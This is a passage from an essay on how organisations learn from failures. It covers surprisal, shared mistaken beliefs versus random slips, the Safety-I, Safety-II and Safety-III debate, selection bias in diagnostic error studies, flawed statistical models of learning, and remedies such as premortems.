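By this measure, the rarer failure is more than twice as informative. But 1,000 cases would include about 50 of the common failures, which carry 216 bits in total, and only one of the rare ones.

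Surprisal also measures how unexpected an event was, not how much anyone can learn from it. In a lottery with a million tickets, the winning number has a surprisal of about 20 bits, but we learn nothing from it about how the lottery works, because every other number was just as likely.

An investigator learns about the cause of a failure only if some rival explanation made that failure more likely. Suppose a supervisor is 99 per cent sure that her pharmacists understand a product correctly. If they do, one dose in 1,000 will be badly wrong, and if they don't, half will be. A single bad dose should raise her estimate that they misunderstand the product from 1 per cent to about 83 per cent. But if she already knows how often they pick up the wrong box, and has no rival explanation to test, one more wrong box should hardly change her mind.

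The first premise is therefore right about many single failures, but it assumes that the rate of slips is known, and often it isn't. Even when each error is dull, the total can be surprising. The hospital nurses who noticed none of their medication errors would have learned a great deal from a count, and the insurance audit found far more disagreement than most executives would expect.

### Whether other people will fail too

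Good evidence supports the second premise. The operators at Three Mile Island repeated an error that a crew at Davis-Besse had made 18 months earlier. If 1,000 pharmacists wrongly believe that a liquid contains 20 mg per millilitre, investigating one overdose and promptly warning the other 999 pharmacists could prevent them from repeating it.

Experts don't always share the same false belief, though. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), a study of 100 cases by Mark Graber and colleagues, found that faulty or inadequate knowledge was an uncommon cause of error. These doctors mostly knew their medicine but were wrong about a particular patient. Another doctor wouldn't have the same false belief about his own patients, though he might also tend to settle on a diagnosis too soon.

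Different people can also make the same slip, as wartime pilots did when they kept confusing the same cockpit controls. An investigation is useful to other people when the failure follows a pattern, even if it surprises no one. For example, a trainee who never learned a dose conversion may have twenty classmates who missed the same lesson.

Ordinary errors also deserve study because they can do more harm in total. Suppose each of 1,000 pharmacies hands over ten wrong boxes a year, and rearranging the shelves would prevent half of them, or 5,000 errors every year. If each pharmacy would give out five doubled doses before it noticed the new bottle, an early warning would also prevent 5,000 errors, but only once. With these invented figures, the shelves should come first if every error does equal harm. If the doubled doses were usually fatal and the wrong tablets usually harmless, the warning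 should come first.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein make this kind of case for studying noise, which they consider both costly and neglected. Cutting noise² reduces the mean squared error by exactly as much as an equal cut in bias². Yet an underwriter's price can look reasonable until someone compares it with a colleague's, so a company with noisy judgments may have no single failure to investigate.

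Their argument shows that noise deserves attention, though perhaps not always research. A hospital that knows its staff confuse two boxes already knows enough to separate them, and may need money for shelves more than another study. The doubled concentration is different because nobody knows what to fix until someone investigates.

### Studying what goes right

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, object to learning about safety mainly from failures of any kind. Under the approach they call Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and investigators "find and fix" the causes when something does. If an operation fails once in 10,000 times, investigators examine the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. Under Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right, and investigators try to understand how people achieve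 that.

Hollnagel and colleagues' central claim is that success and failure come from the same conduct. Clinicians are often short of time, equipment or information, so they adjust their work to cope. These adjustments nearly always succeed, but occasionally several combine badly. Something that goes wrong today has probably gone right many times before, so Hollnagel and colleagues would begin by asking how it usually works.

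The pharmacist's overdose supports them in one respect. For years she had divided by twenty without reading the label, so an observer could have noticed the habit on an ordinary day and asked what would happen if the concentration changed, before anyone was hurt. But she failed because she didn't adjust to a new condition, which is hard to describe as an adjustment that combined badly with others.

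The engineer Nancy Leveson rejects much of this account. In *Safety-III* (2026), she says that purely reactive safety work has never been normal practice in any industry. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments without waiting for an infection. She also finds "going right" too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota and release more poison on the same day, so having more things go right doesn't guarantee that fewer will go wrong.

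Leveson's other objection is that repeated success makes people confident that a procedure is safe in general, when it has only been shown to be safe under the conditions they have already met. She thinks most major accidents result from this overconfidence. Investigating an accident, by contrast, can expose a false assumption about how a system operates.

For wrong maps, this objection is correct about counting successes. The driver learned nothing about Mill Lane from her trips to work. But Hollnagel and colleagues want people to watch how work succeeds as well as count successes, and observers can notice a risky habit before it causes harm. But they can't rely on seeing the exception. If it arises once in 1,000 cases, they would have to watch about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

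Leveson prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers begin with a dangerous state, such as a patient receiving the wrong medicine, and work out every way the system could reach it. They then try to prevent each one through design. For example, manufacturers can give feeding tubes and drips different connectors so that nobody can join them. The method doesn't require an accident or long observation, but engineers will still miss a danger if they share the false belief that causes it.

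The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary and would keep many existing methods, while Leveson also wants people to monitor ordinary operations. Another reply, *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* (2018), argues against dismissing Safety-I just because organisations have sometimes carried it out badly.

### What a file of failures leaves out

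Researchers who collect only failures can see what the failures have in common, but not whether successes share it. This statistical problem is called selection on the outcome.

Graber and colleagues found their 100 diagnostic errors through autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured patients, 33 of them fatally. Seven involved no fault by anyone. In the other 93, the researchers found 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Problems in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74 per cent of the errors, and system problems such as poor communication contributed to 65 per cent. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor reaches a first diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives.

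The file of errors leaves out doctors who stopped looking early and were right, so we can't conclude from it that doctors should keep looking for longer. The table shows two invented hospitals, each with 1,000 diagnoses and 50 errors.

| | Diagnoses | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, doctor stopped early | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Hospital A, doctor kept looking | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Hospital B, doctor stopped early | 400 | 40 | 10% |
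| Hospital B, doctor kept looking | 600 | 10 | 1.7% |

In both hospitals, 80 per cent of the errors came after a doctor stopped early, so researchers who read only the error files would reach the same conclusion about each. But in Hospital A, doctors who stop early are wrong as often as those who don't, while in Hospital B they are wrong six times as often.

The term "premature closure" makes the problem worse, because a doctor who stops considering other diagnoses early and is right seems efficient. Reviewers who know a diagnosis was wrong are also subject to hindsight bias, and may see premature closure in almost any error.

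A collection of failures can still rule some things out. If faulty knowledge contributed to only a few of the errors, better knowledge would have prevented only a few, whatever happened in the successful cases. This helps anyone deciding whether to send these doctors on another course. However, researchers need a comparison group to find out whether a factor raises the risk. Anderson and colleagues compared chess blunders with sound moves, but the study of 19 airline accidents had no comparison group.

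### Which failures get studied

It isn't clear that surprising failures receive most of the study. Hollnagel and colleagues write that there are thousands of papers on things that go wrong and very few on things that go right. Leveson says that investigating accidents is usually a small part of safety engineering, but neither source gives a count.

Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1984) came closer to measuring attention in *The Citation Bias*, where they reported that researchers cited studies of poor judgment more often than studies of good judgment. Evans (1984) replied in *In defense of the citation bias in the judgment literature* that they had left out research on deductive reasoning, where they would have struggled to find articles reporting good performance. But a student failing a logic puzzle is different from a skilled person failing at a familiar task, so these citations don't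 measure how much attention surprising failures get.

Some evidence suggests, however, that surprising failures are neglected. *Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (Schiff, Hasan and colleagues, 2009), which analysed 583 errors reported by physicians, calls missed and delayed diagnoses common but understudied. A missed diagnosis by a good doctor is often a surprising failure. The hospital whose staff reported almost none of their medication errors neglected slips, but it presumably overlooked many mistakes too.

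Attention to failures seems to depend heavily on how much harm results. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during launch but completed its mission. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports little follow-up. In January 2003 Columbia also lost foam at launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven, leading to a major investigation and 29 recommendations. Much of the information was available before anyone died, because the Atlantis launch had already shown that foam could break off and hit the vehicle.

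Hollnagel and colleagues think people wrongly assume that the worst accidents have the most to teach. Investigators have limited time, so they study the severe cases and put the others off indefinitely. Small, frequent events are often easier to understand, and their combined losses can be larger.

Blame also affects which failures investigators see. The management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives how many of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy, and they usually said 2 to 5 per cent. When she asked how many were treated as blameworthy, they said 70 to 90 per cent. Edmondson, whose account appears in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, concludes that many failures go unreported as a result. The figures are only executives' estimates. But if people hide the failures that would embarrass them most, experts with good reputations may hide the surprising ones.

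### Whether organisations learn from failure

Research on rocket launches seems to offer impressive support for the third premise, that people can correct a wrong map once someone finds the error. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared what organisations learned from successful and failed launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they also retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures, compared with 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes.

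Madsen and Desai inferred this knowledge from a statistical model that related each launch's result to the organisation's earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that such models can indicate learning where there is none.

Someone who makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, and never learns anything can still appear to learn from failing. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes grows, so each failure comes when the successes are at their highest for that number of past failures. A model that compares attempts with equal numbers of past failures will therefore show successes making the next failure more likely. Since the real failure rate never changes, a second false effect offsets the first in the model's estimates, and past failures seem to make the next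 failure less likely.

A second problem makes this false result look statistically significant far more often than the usual tests allow. When the researchers applied the standard model to American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure, transplant centres seemed to learn from deaths. But the effect was only about half as large as the one the model produced from random data.

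They then used a simpler method to test whether a patient was less likely to die if the previous patient at the same centre had died within a day. In 111,599 transplants, the risk was about 0.8 percentage points higher after such a death, allowing for differences between patients. The usual risk was a little over 1 per cent. The estimate was imprecise, and earlier deaths were not generally related to the next result. The researchers found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

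The centres may still have learned something. A centre may have a bad spell in which deaths cluster, and it may take years to change its methods. The researchers also didn't reanalyse the rocket launches. They list Madsen and Desai's study among those with a similar model, but accept that differences in its details may have reduced the problem. For now, the figure of 89 per cent is weak evidence.

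Neither study tested learning from surprising failures in particular. About 9 per cent of the launches failed, so engineers must have expected some losses. Death is a known risk of a liver transplant, and a patient can die even if nobody makes an error. By the first premise, a surgeon shouldn't learn much from one more death of that kind.

Other cases suggest that correction is possible but often too narrow, so it may leave similar errors in place. The seaweed farmers changed their methods once researchers pointed out what they had missed, but KataGo still lost to variations on an attack it had been trained to resist.

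The fourth premise has better support, but it applies to slips as well as wrong maps, since the hospital nurses hadn't noticed their missed doses either. Still, a second look can reveal a slip, whereas a wrong map also misleads the person checking.

### Remedies for random error and for wrong maps

Averaging, checklists and second checks work well against random error because one person's lapse rarely coincides with another's. Suppose a pharmacist picks the wrong box once in 200 times and a colleague misses one wrong box in ten. If their errors are independent, a wrong box will reach a patient only once in 2,000 times. But if the pharmacist doubles doses because he wrongly believes that a liquid medicine contains 20 mg per millilitre, and nine colleagues in ten believe the same, a second check will let through at least 90 per cent of the doubled doses.

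| Remedy | Against random error | Against a wrong map |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging several judgments | Reduces noise if the judgments are independent | Leaves any error that everyone shares |
| Checklist | Catches forgotten steps | Helps if an item makes people look at the feature that changed |
| Second person or backup system | Catches most slips if it fails independently | Helps little if it relies on the same false belief |
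| Varied practice cases | May make a task more familiar, but lapses remain | Exposes the error if the cases include the exception |
| Challenge from an outsider | Works much like a second check | Helps if the outsider has a different map |
| Deliberate search for exceptions | Does little | Tests beliefs that ordinary work leaves alone |

Varied cases helped the wandering taxi network handle detours. Variety is less useful when the important exception is rare, because trainees would have to work through thousands of ordinary cases to meet it. An instructor who knows about the exception can put it in the first lesson. If nobody knows about it, someone has to look for it, perhaps by asking which parts of the job have never changed and what would happen if they did.

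In a "premortem," which Gary Klein describes in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a team looks for ways its project could fail by imagining that it already has and listing plausible reasons. People with doubts often keep quiet while a plan is under discussion, and the exercise makes it acceptable to voice them. It might have helped a junior officer like Siman-Tov, whose superior didn't pass on his warnings in 1973.

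In *The premortem*, Collins describes a trial in which Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, and others used methods such as listing pros and cons or only cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as those lists did. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

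Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. The students were assessing a plan on paper, so the change in their confidence doesn't show that they had found its real weaknesses. A premortem also draws on what its participants already know. The driver would probably have imagined a flat tyre or heavy traffic before she imagined that Mill Lane didn't exist. A colleague who lived near the brick wall could have told her that the road wasn't there.

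Remedies for random error can make a mistaken model more dangerous. If an insurance company replaces its underwriters' judgments with one formula, it eliminates the noise between them. But if the formula overlooks a new type of fraud, the company will underprice every policy exposed to it, whereas a few suspicious underwriters might have charged more. The company could use the formula for all its policies and still have two underwriters price one file in fifty without seeing the formula's result. If both repeatedly set much higher prices than the formula for the same sort of firm, the company should find out what they have noticed.
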